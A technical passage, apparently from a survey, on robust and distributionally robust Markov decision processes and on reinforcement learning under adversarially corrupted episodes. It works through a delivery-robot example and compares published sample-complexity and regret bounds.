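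The Bellman equation also works for r-rectangular sets if rewards do not depend on the next state. In these sets, every transition distribution is a known mixture of the same r distributions, called factors, and Nature chooses the factors. For example, bad weather might slow every road at once, but some roads more than others. Under this condition on rewards, the worst choice for each factor is the one with the lowest average of V, whatever the state or action, so one choice of factors is worst everywhere. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor.

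The "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model is also tractable. Nature may depart from the nominal kernel at most k times in a run, and the agent knows how many departures have occurred. Adding that count to the state makes the problem (s, a)-rectangular again.

With two parcels and a total variation radius of 0.3, the robot's best plan is to take the long route twice if Nature may deviate on both deliveries. This plan has a robust value of 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.42) = 0.714. If Nature may deviate only once, the robot still starts with the long route. Nature does the most harm by deviating on the first delivery. The robot can then safely take the short route for the second parcel, which gives a robust value of 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 0.91. If Nature doesn't deviate on the first delivery, the robot takes the long route again.

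This resembles a corruption budget applied after deployment. Its weakness is that the agent must know whether the probabilities have changed, and a robot that fails on the short route usually cannot tell a change from bad luck. The same limitation affects k-rectangular sets, a generalisation in which the agent tracks which of at most k sets of future kernels is still possible.

### Transitions that change at every step

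So far Nature has kept the same kernel throughout, but conditions on real roads change from day to day. Grand-Clément lets Nature choose new transitions from U at every step, using the whole history, and proves two theorems about the effect of this change, which depends on what Nature sees before it chooses.

If Nature sees the current state and the agent's action before choosing, it can harm a stationary policy exactly as much as the worst fixed kernel in the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains U. If it sees the state but must choose before the agent acts, the same holds with the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U. When U is already rectangular in the matching sense, that set is U itself, so Nature does no more harm by reacting at every step than the worst fixed kernel in U does.

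The proof uses the same idea as the Bellman equation. Once the agent's stationary policy is fixed, Nature faces an ordinary MDP. If Nature sees the agent's action, its states are the pairs (s, a), and its moves at each pair are the distributions in U(s, a). An ordinary MDP has a stationary best policy, which for Nature is a fixed kernel, so Nature gains nothing by remembering the past or changing its choice over time.

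The guarantee depends on whether the set matches what Nature sees. In the road-crew example, the robot guaranteed 0.525 by tossing a weighted coin. If the crew can see which route the coin selects before acting, it can move 0.3 on that route, and the best guarantee falls to 0.42.

The theorems also show that a stationary policy is optimal against either kind of changing Nature. Let V* be the solution of the robust Bellman equation, and let the agent follow the policy that attains it. Whatever transitions Nature chooses from the set at each step, the expected reward plus the discounted expected V* of the next state is at least V* of the current state. Adding these inequalities over all steps, with discounting, shows that the expected total discounted reward is at least V* of the starting state.

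History-dependent policies lose their advantage in this setting. The robot that found the open road could guarantee 9.5 only because the same road stayed closed. If Nature can close a different road each day, yesterday's result is useless, and no policy guarantees more than 5. A robust value computed for a fixed kernel therefore still holds under a changing kernel if the policy is stationary, but may not if the policy depends on history.

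Without rectangularity, the equivalence can fail even for a stationary policy. Grand-Clément's counterexample has two states, one action and a reward of 1 whenever the agent stays where it is. One kernel sends the agent to state 0 from either state, another sends it to state 1 from either state, and U contains these two and all their mixtures. The agent starts in state 0, and γ = 0.9. If Nature alternates between the two kernels, the agent moves at every step and earns nothing. A fixed kernel in U cannot do this, because it sends the agent to state 0 with the same probability λ from both states. The worst fixed kernel has λ = 17/36 and gives the agent an expected discounted return of about 4.99.

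The set excludes the one fixed kernel that would swap the states, but its rectangular enlargement includes that kernel. A designer who computed 4.99 for this policy and then deployed it where transitions can change would have no guarantee.

Nature can alternate in this example even if it has to choose before seeing the current state, since it can predict where the agent is. When Nature can't see the current state before choosing, it generally has to form beliefs about it, as in a partially observable MDP, and the agent's best policy may vary over time. In an example from Grand-Clément, a policy that changes after the first step guarantees 5/16, while the best stationary policy guarantees only 3/10.

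*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines 36 cases. The agent and the adversary can each use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state, and these options are combined with different kinds of rectangular set. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value in every case with an (s, a)-rectangular set, and in every case with a convex s-rectangular set and an agent that may randomise. It can fail in two of the nine cases when the s-rectangular set is not convex, and in three of nine when the agent must act deterministically. In the failing cases, the agent can learn something about the adversary from past steps and exploit it, as the robot did with the closed road.

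### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

Wang and colleagues use the term "distributionally robust reinforcement learning" for learning in the robust MDPs described so far. The name fits because each row of a kernel is a probability distribution over next states, and Nature picks the worst one from the set.

In operations research, a distributionally robust MDP is strictly a different model, in which the transition kernel is itself random and the designer does not know its distribution. Suppose the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 on good days and 0.5 on bad ones, and the designer knows only that between 50 and 80 per cent of days are bad. Researchers call the set of possible distributions over good and bad days an ambiguity set.

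In the standard version, a fresh kernel is drawn at every step, independently across states, and the agent does not see it. Only the average kernel then matters, because drawing a success rate and then an outcome gives each outcome the same probability as drawing it at the average rate. If 50 per cent of days are bad, the short route's average success rate is 0.70, and if 80 per cent are bad, it is 0.58. The problem is therefore equivalent to a robust MDP in which the rate lies between 0.58 and 0.70, and the robot should take the long route. Grand-Clément proves this equivalence for any such model whose set of average kernels is closed and convex. It also holds if Nature may change the distribution from one step to the next.

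The equivalence holds only if the environment keeps redrawing the kernel. If it draws a kernel once and never changes it, the agent can learn which one it faces, and the average kernel is no longer enough to evaluate a policy. Finding an optimal policy is then intractable in general, even with two possible kernels and known probabilities. Readers of a "distributionally robust" paper should therefore check whether the set contains transition distributions or distributions over kernels, and how often the environment draws a new kernel.

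### Choosing the radius

A designer may need the radius to cover sampling error, deployment shift or both. For sampling error, the designer can choose a confidence level and use the data to make each U(s, a) just large enough to meet that level, with smaller radii for state-action pairs that have more observations in the log.

All the sets have to contain the true transition probabilities at once. Suppose the log contains 100 trips by each of the two routes, and each route has two possible outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a radius of 0.148 for both sets to contain the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 state-action pairs with 100 observations each, the radius would have to be 0.23. With 10,000 trips by each of the two routes, it would be 0.015.

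Collecting more data of this kind doesn't show how much the roads will change after deployment. The designer has to set that part of the radius from other sources, such as records of past roadworks or the known limits of a simulator. In the worst case, the total variation distances from sampling error and from later changes add up, so a designer with 100 trips per route who also expects shifts of up to 0.1 needs a radius of 0.248. At that radius, the robot should still take the short route, but only by a small margin.

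Since the choice switches at a radius of 0.25, the designer only needs to judge whether the shift could plausibly exceed 0.25, which is often easier than predicting its size. Computing the robust policy over a range of radii and finding where it changes is therefore more informative than solving the problem once.

### The charge of over-conservatism

Critics object that robust policies give up too much ordinary performance to guard against unlikely events, and the delivery example supports this objection. At ρ = 0.3, the robot with one parcel takes the long route, which raises its guarantee from 0.40 to 0.42 but loses 0.1 on every delivery if the transitions don't change. If a shift moves the same amount of probability on both routes, the long route is better only when that amount is between 0.25 and 0.3.

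Long horizons make the guarantee even more conservative, because a rectangular set lets Nature use the full radius at every step. For the robot that makes deliveries indefinitely, the best nominal value is 6, and a radius of 0.1 reduces the guarantee to 2.84. Rectangularity can also combine events that exclude each other, such as a storm hitting the north of a city and a storm hitting only the south. Wang and colleagues warn that too strong an adversary makes an agent prepare for "unrealistic worst-case scenarios", although one that is too weak leaves out changes the agent may face.

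One response has been to link the uncertainty across states, and researchers proposed r-rectangular sets partly for this reason. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when rewards do not depend on the next state, which is the case where these sets are tractable, every stationary policy has the same robust value under an r-rectangular set as under its rectangular enlargement. In this case, an r-rectangular set may describe the uncertainty more accurately, but it cannot make the policy less cautious, and the enlargement can replace it without loss.

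Other changes do raise the robot's guarantee. Linking the actions within a state raised it from 0.42 to 0.525 in the road-crew example, and allowing one deviation instead of two raised it from 0.714 to 0.91. The first gain assumes that Nature cannot see the coin toss, and the second assumes that Nature deviates only once and that the robot can tell when it has.

The results on changing transitions provide a different defence. If conditions can vary at every step and in every state, the rectangular worst case can happen, and a less cautious figure would be wrong. The objection is stronger when the environment will change once and then stay fixed, because a stationary robust policy keeps guarding against kernels that the agent's experience could rule out.

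For this situation, Wang and colleagues propose a history-dependent policy that explores, estimates the fixed kernel and then acts on the estimate. They prove that it approaches the best possible guarantee as the effective horizon grows. Exploration causes some failures, which a parcel service can tolerate more easily than a hospital.

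## Learning a robust policy from clean data

Robust value iteration requires the nominal transition probabilities, but a designer usually has only samples drawn from them, from a simulator, an old log or the robot's own training. The learned policy must therefore withstand sampling error as well as deployment shift. In the results below, the radius ρ covers only deployment shift, and the algorithm handles sampling error separately.

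These results all assume clean data, meaning that every recorded next state was actually sampled from the nominal MDP. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume N independent draws from the nominal kernel for each state-action pair. The error in an estimated probability then comes only from random sampling and falls like 1/√N.

Researchers measure the difficulty of learning by sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within α of the best robust value. The bounds below assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and they leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

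### With a simulator

With a simulator, the standard method is to draw N next states for every state-action pair, centre the uncertainty set on the observed frequencies, and run robust value iteration with that set.

For years nobody knew whether learning a robust policy took more data than learning an ordinary one. The ordinary requirement lay between all the proven upper bounds (numbers of samples that suffice) and all the lower bounds (numbers that no method can do without). Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that the answer depends on the type of uncertainty set. Learning a robust policy never takes more samples when the set is defined by total variation, but it can when the set is defined by the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of p(s′) × (1 − q(s′)/p(s′))² over next states.

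The table uses the tighter chi-squared bounds from Chen and colleagues. The last column assumes γ = 0.99 and sets each radius so that the success rate of the robot's short route can fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

| Task | Total samples needed | Relative to the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | SA / [(1 − γ)³α²] | 1 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | SA / [(1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, ρ) × α²] | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.048 | ordinary number × a factor between 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) and 1 + √ρ/(1 − γ) | about 6 to 23 |

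The total variation figure has a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. For chi-squared sets, the upper and lower bounds agree when the radius is very small or at least about 1, but differ in between.

Total variation reduces the number of samples needed because it shrinks the differences in value between states. Nature can always move probability ρ to the worst state, so a good state's advantage over the worst one carries over to the next step with a weight of at most γ(1 − ρ). The robust values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 9, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP. When next states differ less in value, errors in their estimated probabilities have less effect on the value estimate.

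Chi-squared sets can magnify sampling error because their shape depends on the estimated probabilities. Suppose a route fails on 1 per cent of trips, and the designer simulates 50 trips and sees no failures, which happens about 60 per cent of the time. The estimated success rate is then 1 instead of 0.99. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the estimated worst-case success rate is 0.90 instead of 0.89, so the error is still 0.01. With a chi-squared radius of 1, the true worst case is also 0.89, but the estimate is 1, so the error grows to 0.11. This happens because a chi-squared set around an estimate with no failures contains only that estimate.

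A robust policy can take fewer samples to learn than an ordinary one when both tasks allow the same absolute error α. If the designer instead wants an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible difference in value between states, α is 1 in the ordinary task and about 0.09 in the robust one, and the robust task takes about 12 times as many samples.

Total variation and chi-squared are only two of many possible uncertainty sets. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes tight bounds for broad families of sets as an open question.

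### With a fixed dataset

A simulator gives every action the same number of samples, but a log may contain thousands of trips by one route and four by another. A learner that plugs the observed frequencies into a robust MDP guards against deployment shift, but it can still be misled by a lucky streak in a small sample.

Double pessimism guards against both. Jose Blanchet, Miao Lu, Tong Zhang and Han Zhong gave the approach its name in a 2023 paper. Let C be the set of kernels statistically consistent with the log, and let U(P) be the uncertainty set centred on kernel P. The learner solves

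max over π of [ min over P in C of [ min over P′ in U(P) of V(π, P′) ] ].

The minimum over C accounts for sampling error and the minimum over U(P) for deployment shift. Suppose the robot's log also includes a few trips through a tunnel, and the designer allows for shifts of up to 0.1 in total variation. The last column adds a one-sided 95 per cent margin for sampling error, calculated using Hoeffding's inequality.

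| Route | Log | Estimated value | Worst case, shift only | Worst case, shift and sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 4 of 4 on time | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Short | 280 of 400 on time | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Long | 1,000 of 1,000 late | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The robot takes the tunnel with only the allowance for shift, and the short route with both layers. If the tunnel's true success rate is 0.5, its robust value is 0.4, which is 0.2 less than the short route's. A route with that success rate produces four successes in a row one time in 16.

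Pessimism can't make up for missing data about the best policy. Ordinary offline learning requires the log to cover the states and actions that the best policy visits in the nominal MDP, while the robust problem requires it to cover those that the best robust policy visits under any kernel in the uncertainty set. A coverage coefficient measures how much more often that policy could visit a state-action pair, under any of these kernels, than the pair appears in the log.

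Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, list the 2023 method as needing C_rob × H⁴S²A/α² samples with total variation sets, where C_rob is this coefficient. The log can leave out routes that the best robust policy never takes, but if roadworks could divert the robot into side streets, the log has to show what happens there. A log from a period without roadworks may contain no such records, in which case the coefficient is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

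### With live interaction

A robot that collects its own data can try the tunnel again instead of assuming the worst about it. For this setting the usual score is robust regret. Write V_U(π) for the robust value of policy π and V*_U for the best robust value. If the learner plays πₖ in episode k, then

Robust regret(K) = [V*_U − V_U(π₁)] + … + [V*_U − V_U(π_K)].

As with ordinary regret, if this total grows more slowly than K, a policy picked at random from the K policies is close to the best one in expectation.

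The learner gathers all its data in the nominal MDP but is evaluated on the worst environment in the uncertainty set, which it never enters, so it can't observe how well it is doing. In ordinary learning, low rewards eventually reveal a bad policy, but here a policy can collect high rewards throughout training and still have a low robust value.

Lu and colleagues prove that this can make learning impossible with total variation sets. Their example has two states, which can stand for a robot on the road and a robot in a ditch. The reward is 1 for each step on the road and 0 for each step in the ditch. Each episode starts on the road and lasts three steps, and in the nominal MDP the robot never leaves the road. The robot can try two manoeuvres to get out of the ditch. One works with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.3, but the robot isn't told which is which.

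With a radius of 0.1, the worst kernel puts the robot in the ditch with probability 0.1 after the first step. Choosing the wrong manoeuvre there lowers the robust value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06. The robot never enters the ditch during training, so it learns nothing about the manoeuvres. Whatever rule it follows, in at least one of the two possible cases it loses an average of 0.03 or more per episode, however many episodes it trains for. Over 10,000 episodes, the loss is at least 300. With longer episodes, Lu and colleagues show that the robust regret can grow in proportion to ρHK.

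With a simulator, the designer could place the robot in the ditch and test both manoeuvres. A log that included recoveries from the ditch would also be enough. The problem arises only in live interaction, and it remains even if the robot occasionally reaches the ditch. If the robot slid into it once in 10,000 episodes, ten attempts at recovery would take about 100,000 episodes.

One way to avoid the problem is to assume, as Lu and colleagues do, that the best robust value is zero in some state. They call this the vanishing minimal value assumption, and the "fail-state" assumed in earlier work is a special case of it. With total variation, Nature moves probability to the state with the lowest value. If a robot in the ditch can earn nothing whatever it does, it doesn't need to know which manoeuvre is better there, and it can compute the worst case from its experience on the road. The assumption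 suits tasks in which failure ends all reward, as when a failed delivery strands the delivery robot for the rest of the episode, but it excludes tasks where recovery matters.

Under this assumption, the algorithm needs about min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/α² episodes. This equals the ordinary requirement of H³SA/α² when ρ is at most 1/H, and is smaller for a larger radius. A simulator gives the same kind of saving.

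*ORVIT* (2026), the conference version of Ghosh, Atia and Wang's work on online robust learning, describes a different assumption, taken from a 2025 paper by He, Liu, Wang and Xu. It caps the ratio of how often any state is visited under the worst kernel to how often it is visited under the nominal kernel. This rules out the ditch, but a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot check whether the assumption holds.

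The remaining option is to choose a different uncertainty set. A chi-squared set, like a KL set, contains no transition that the nominal MDP rules out, so the robot that never leaves the road in training does not have to prepare for the ditch. Ghosh and colleagues also say that rarely visited states do not affect these sets, and they use this to justify learning without either assumption. However, the guarantee no longer covers events that never happen in the nominal MDP.

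### Optimism around a pessimistic value

The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, also called ORVIT, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Estimate the nominal transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each state and action, compute the reward plus the worst-case average of the next state's value, over the uncertainty set around the estimate.
3. Add a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that action in that state more often. This gives an upper estimate of the robust value. Subtracting the bonus in a parallel calculation gives a lower estimate.
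4. In each state, take the action with the highest upper estimate, and record what happens.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns one of the policies it played, chosen at random. The lower estimates don't directly affect the choice of action, but the chi-squared version uses the gap between the two estimates to set the bonus.

The learner is pessimistic about deployment when it takes the worst case in step 2, but the bonus in step 3 makes it optimistic about what it has not yet measured. If the robot uses a chi-squared radius of 0.02, the short route's robust value is 0.635, and the long route's is 0.6 because its outcome is certain. After ten trips by the short route, only five have arrived on time, so the estimated worst case is 0.43. A bonus of 0.3 would raise the upper estimate to 0.73. The robot has taken the long route many times, so its bonus there is only 0.02 and the upper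 estimate is 0.62. The robot therefore tries the short route again, and more trips correct the unlucky estimate. Without the bonus, it would have settled on the long route. A double-pessimistic learner with the same ten trips would also take the long route, which would be the right choice because it can't collect more data.

Ghosh and colleagues state the following bounds. P_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal MDP, and κ is the KL radius.

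| Set | Steps of experience for error α | Robust regret, upper bound | Robust regret, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/α² | √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) | √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK) |
| KL | H⁵ exp(2H²)SA/(P_min κ²α²) | √(H⁴ exp(2H²)SAK/(P_min κ²)) | √(H⁴SAK/((1 − P_min)κ²)) |

The two regret bounds are identical for chi-squared sets, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors without either of the assumptions above. Two checks count against that conclusion.

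As the radius shrinks to zero, the problem becomes ordinary learning, where a regret of √(SAH³K) is achievable. The stated lower bound tends to √(SAH⁴K), which is larger by a factor of √H, so the bound can't hold uniformly for very small radii.

The upper bound appears too low for large radii and long horizons. Suppose the robot passes up to 20 junctions in a row. In the nominal MDP, it has an even chance at each junction of turning onto a safe road, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Otherwise it continues towards a remote depot, where only one of two actions is likely to yield any reward. A chi-squared radius of 1 lets Nature turn an even chance into a certainty, so in the worst case the robot always reaches the depot and its return depends on choosing the right action there. In training, it reaches the depot about once in a million episodes. Each extra junction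 doubles the number of training episodes needed, whereas the stated bound grows only as a power of H.

So either the constants in the bound grow exponentially with the horizon, or the theorem needs a further condition, such as the cap on visits that He and coauthors assume. The problem is milder when the radius ρ is small. Nature can make a transition certain only if its nominal probability is at least 1/(1 + ρ). In a chain where the worst kernel always reaches the depot, it therefore gets there at most (1 + ρ)^H times as often as the nominal kernel. That factor is only about 7 for ρ = 0.05 and H = 40. Chains of this kind are therefore a weaker objection to the chi-squared bound when ρ is small compared with 1/H.

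The KL bound includes an explicit factor of exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a horizon of only 5, so the bound is useless as a guide to how much data to collect. It also goes to infinity as κ approaches zero, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary one, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative there. According to them, the KL bound of He and coauthors has no exponential factor, so it is much smaller whenever the cap on visits is moderate.

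The KL lower bound doesn't show that the large factors are necessary. Ghosh and colleagues state it with 1 − P_min in the theorem but with P_min in a summary table, and the proof sketch in the earlier version of the paper leads to 1 − P_min. With 1 − P_min, the lower bound has no counterpart to either exp(2H²) or 1/P_min.

The experiments support the algorithm better than the bounds do. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on a gambling game with a biased coin and on Frozen Lake, a grid world with slippery ice, with horizons of 40 and 80. Over 2,000 episodes, averaged across ten runs, it had lower robust regret than both UCB-VI, a standard optimistic learner with no robustness, and the algorithm of He and coauthors. Both environments are small, and the evaluation used the same type of uncertainty set as the training.

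### What robust regret leaves out

Robust regret does not measure the return a learner earns during training. The robot that took the long route 1,000 times to guard against roadworks had a robust regret of 0 but a nominal regret of 100. If the training deliveries go to real customers, the designer has to track nominal regret as well.

A bound on robust regret also does not imply any tolerance of false samples. Suppose a route's true success rate is 0.5, and a forger relabels half of the failures as successes, which raises the apparent rate to 0.75. With a total variation radius of 0.1 for deployment shift, the learner estimates a worst-case rate of 0.65, but the true worst case is 0.40. If the forger keeps altering the same share of the records, collecting more data makes the learner more confident in this false guarantee. The one-sided 95 per cent margin for sampling error falls from 0.12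 with 100 records to 0.012 with 10,000, while the estimate stays 0.25 too high.

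## Learning while an adversary corrupts some episodes

A learner can cope with corrupted data only if the amount is limited. Lykouris and colleagues let the adversary corrupt C of the K episodes. In each of those, it may replace the entire MDP, including the starting state, rewards and transition probabilities. The adversary acts after seeing the history and the learner's randomised policy, but before the learner makes its random draws while following that policy. The learner doesn't know C and never finds out which episodes were corrupted.

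The regret compares each episode with the best policy for the environment the learner actually faced. If Mₖ is the MDP of episode k and V(π, Mₖ) is the value of policy π in it, then

Regret = Σ over k of [max over π of V(π, Mₖ) − V(πₖ, Mₖ)].

This is at most the nominal regret plus CH. In a clean episode, Mₖ is the nominal MDP, so the term in brackets is that episode's nominal regret. In a corrupted episode, each of the H rewards lies between 0 and 1, so the term is at most H, and the C corrupted episodes add at most CH in total. The clean episodes add at most the nominal regret over all episodes, because no episode's nominal regret is negative.

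No learner can avoid the CH term, up to a constant factor. Suppose every step offers two actions. The adversary sees the learner's action probabilities, so in each corrupted episode it can assign reward 1 to the less likely action and 0 to the other. The learner then receives at most 0.5 per step on average, while the best policy for that episode receives 1, so the learner loses at least CH/2 over C corrupted episodes. Since every learner incurs this loss, Lykouris and colleagues exclude it and study the nominal regret.

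### Measuring the corruption

Counting episodes treats a slight change and a complete replacement alike. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure magnitudes instead. They write T for the number of episodes and scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. To find the corruption c_t in episode t, assign any values between 0 and 1 to the next states, and compute the reward plus the average next value of every action, once under the nominal MDP and once under the corrupted one. Then c_t is H times the largest difference over all states, actions and assignments. There are two ways to combine these numbers:

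C^a = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

C^r = √(T × (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_T²)).

C^a is T times the average corruption and C^r is T times its root mean square. The two are equal if every episode has the same corruption, and otherwise C^r is larger. (Chen, Du and Jamieson use the symbol C^r for something else, the total corruption of rewards.)

In the delivery example, a forger relabelled 150 successful trips by the short route as failures. The adversary in these models acts before a trip's outcome exists. Since 70 per cent of short-route trips would succeed, it has to block the route on about 214 trips to prevent about 150 successes. The number of corrupted episodes is therefore about 214. Each block lowers a trip's chance of success by 0.7, so C^a is 214 × 0.7, or about 150. Over 10,000 deliveries, C^r is about 1,020.

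Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use a different regret. Like Lykouris and colleagues, they value policies in the environments the learner faced, but they compare the learner with the best single policy over all the episodes. A robot that takes the long route 10,000 times earns 6,000. Always taking the short route would have earned 0.7 on each of the 9,786 unblocked days, or 6,850 in total, so the robot's regret is 850. Its nominal regret is 1,000, and the difference of 150 is C^a. Jin and colleagues note that the two regrets differ by at most on the order of the total corruption.

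### What 150 forged trips cost

Suppose the robot tries each route 1,000 times, then uses the one with the better average for the remaining 8,000 deliveries. After the forgery, the short route's average is 0.55 and the long route's is 0.60, so the robot chooses the long route. Each trip by the long route adds 0.1 to the nominal regret, so the 1,000 trial trips add 100 and the 8,000 later deliveries add 800, for a total of 900. Without the forgery, the total would have been 100. The best known bounds grow like √T + C, which is 100 + 150 = 250 here, ignoring constants.

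The robot loses so much because it never checks its decision again. But continued exploration is not enough by itself. A standard optimistic robot scores each route by its average reward plus √(2 ln T / N), where N is the number of trips by that route, and takes the route with the higher score. Its choice is predictable, so the adversary can block the short route whenever the robot is about to take it. After 52 blocked trips, the short route's average reward would be 0 and its score would be 0.595. The long route's score is always above 0.6, so the robot would not choose the short route again. The adversary therefore has to block at most 52 trips. The robot takes the long route on all the other days, and its regret is about 995.

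### A bonus that allows for false records

If the learner knows C, it can enlarge the bonus to account for corruption. At most C of an action's N records are false, so the false records can shift the average by at most C/N. The learner adds C/N to the usual margin for sampling error.

With 150 forged failures among N trips, the short route's average is about 0.7 − 150/N. The extra bonus of 150/N offsets this drop, so the route's score stays at or above its true value of 0.7 with high probability. The robot therefore keeps returning to the short route, and the forged failures make up a shrinking share of its records.

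The long route also receives the extra bonus, so the defence loses some reward. Ignoring the margin for sampling error, the robot still chooses the long route while 0.6 + 150/N is above 0.7, which lasts for 1,500 trips. Each trip loses 0.1 on average, for a total loss of 150. In general, an action that is worse by Δ stays attractive for about C/Δ trials and loses Δ on each, so every inferior action loses about C in total, whatever the size of Δ.

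A tabular MDP has finitely many states and actions, which form SA state-action pairs, so the same reasoning suggests that corruption adds about CSA to the total regret. *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) proves a regret bound with this term, √(SAK) + S²A + CSA up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that is given the number of corrupted episodes.

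The constants in such results can be large. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues puts a confidence interval around each estimated transition probability, and the interval's width includes the term 64 × C^P/N, where C^P is the total L1 corruption of the transitions and N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. If C^P is 150, the interval covers every probability from 0 to 1 until the learner has visited that pair at least 9,600 times. The figure of 250 for the delivery robot is therefore useful for comparing bounds, but it doesn't predict how much a particular algorithm would lose.

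A learner that isn't given C must run with an assumed value. If that value is too high, the learner explores more than it needs to, and if it is too low, the adversary can still trap it. One compromise is to assume C is about √T, since the extra exploration then adds no more regret than the √T that sampling error already causes. Lykouris and colleagues mention a simple algorithm of this kind that tolerates any C below √(T/(SA)). For 10,000 deliveries and two routes, that limit is about 71, which is too low to cover the forgery.

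### Layers of learners

To adapt to an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T learners side by side, numbered by layer:

1. Layer ℓ stores each episode in its own dataset with probability of about 2^(−ℓ). Once 2^ℓ is at least C, the layer expects no more than one corrupted episode in its data, so it only needs a small extra bonus.
2. Before each episode, the calculation starts at the highest layer, which is the least exposed to corruption. That layer computes an upper and a lower estimate of every action's value and rules out any action whose upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate.
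3. The next layer down chooses among the remaining actions and rules out more, and so on down to layer 1.
4. The episode begins under layer 1. At each step there is a small chance that a higher layer takes over.

Layer 8 stores one episode in 256, so on average it stores fewer than one of the 214 blocked trips. But it also stores only about 39 of the 10,000 deliveries, too few to tell a route worth 0.7 from one worth 0.6. If the lower layers have settled on the long route, layer 8 can't correct them in time.

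A layer needs about 1/Δ² clean episodes to detect a gap of Δ, so a layer that stores one in every C episodes needs about C/Δ² episodes in total. The misled layers lose Δ in each of these, or C/Δ altogether, which is why C multiplies the rest of the bound. The worst-case bound, without its factors of S, A and H, is (1 + C)√T + C².

The original bandit algorithm picked at random among the actions it had not yet ruled out. In an MDP, this approach would reach a state that requires H correct actions in a row only about once in 2^H episodes, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that its regret can be exponential in H. Each layer therefore picks the action with the highest upper estimate.

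The robot also goes to different places under different layers, and a higher layer can't correct a mistake about a street it has no data on. Switching layers mid-episode solves this, because the higher layer then collects data from wherever the robot ended up under the lower one. The chance of moving from layer ℓ to layer n at any step is 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH), which is small enough to keep most corrupted episodes out of the higher layers.

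Finally, optimistic algorithms stop choosing a bad action without proving it is bad, so a higher layer has little to pass down. Each layer therefore also computes a second estimate from the data of all the layers, with a bonus enlarged by 2^ℓH²/N, and uses whichever estimate is tighter.

### From multiplying to adding

Lykouris and colleagues left open whether C could be added to √T instead of multiplying it. Chen, Du and Jamieson achieved this by treating each policy as a single action. Their algorithm works in epochs of increasing length. In each epoch, it tries a policy that currently looks worse than the best by Δ about 1/Δ² times, so it tries bad-looking policies less often but never drops them for good. If the adversary makes a good policy look bad early on, the estimate recovers in a later, longer epoch, where the false episodes are a small share of the total.

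Their worst-case bound is √T plus (1 + C^p) × (C^p + C^r), where C^p and C^r are the total corruption of transitions and of rewards. If the adversary alters only rewards, C^p is 0 and the second term is C^r, so only corrupted transitions make the bound quadratic. Against an adversary that sees the learner's action first, the bound is √T + (C^p + C^r)². The method is impractical because it has to evaluate a huge number of policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies.

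A term of C² is also a weak guarantee. No learner can lose more than T over T episodes when each episode's total reward is at most 1, so a bound with this term adds nothing to that limit once C exceeds √T.

Wei and colleagues removed the square through model selection, which means running several algorithms with different assumptions and dropping those that the results contradict:

1. The smallest guess at C is about √T, because a lower guess would not improve the worst-case bound. The other guesses are 2, 4, 8 and more times as large. Each guess has its own learner, which enlarges its bonus accordingly.
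2. A random draw before each episode decides which learner plays. The one with the smallest guess plays at least half the episodes, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on.
3. A learner that plays a quarter of the episodes meets only about a quarter of the corruption, so its bonus only has to cover a quarter of its guess. Because the share halves each time the guess doubles, all the learners after the first need about the same bonus.
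4. After every episode, the algorithm divides each learner's total reward by its share of the episodes, which estimates what that learner would have earned by playing all of them.
5. Suppose one learner falls behind another with a larger guess by more than its own regret bound, sampling error and corruption can explain. The smallest guess must then be too low, so the algorithm drops it and starts again from the next.

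For 10,000 deliveries, the smallest guess might be 128, the first power of 2 above √T. The true C^a is 150, so the learner that assumes 128 may be misled, but the one that assumes 256 is safe. If the first learner keeps taking the long route, it earns less per delivery than the second, and the test eventually removes it.

C now adds to √T because the test compares total rewards, so it stops a misled learner once the accumulated loss reaches about √T + C. Under layering, a mistake instead lasts until a higher layer has enough of its own data to measure the actions.

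The table shows the values of the worst-case tabular bounds for 10,000 episodes and C = 150, ignoring constants and factors of S, A and H. The three unnamed rows are other teams' results from 2020 and 2021, as Wei and colleagues summarise them.

| Bound | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | Lykouris and colleagues | 37,600 |
| √T + C² | Chen, Du and Jamieson | 22,600 |
| (1 + C)^(1/4) × T^(3/4) | | 3,505 |
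| √T + C^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | | 2,566 |
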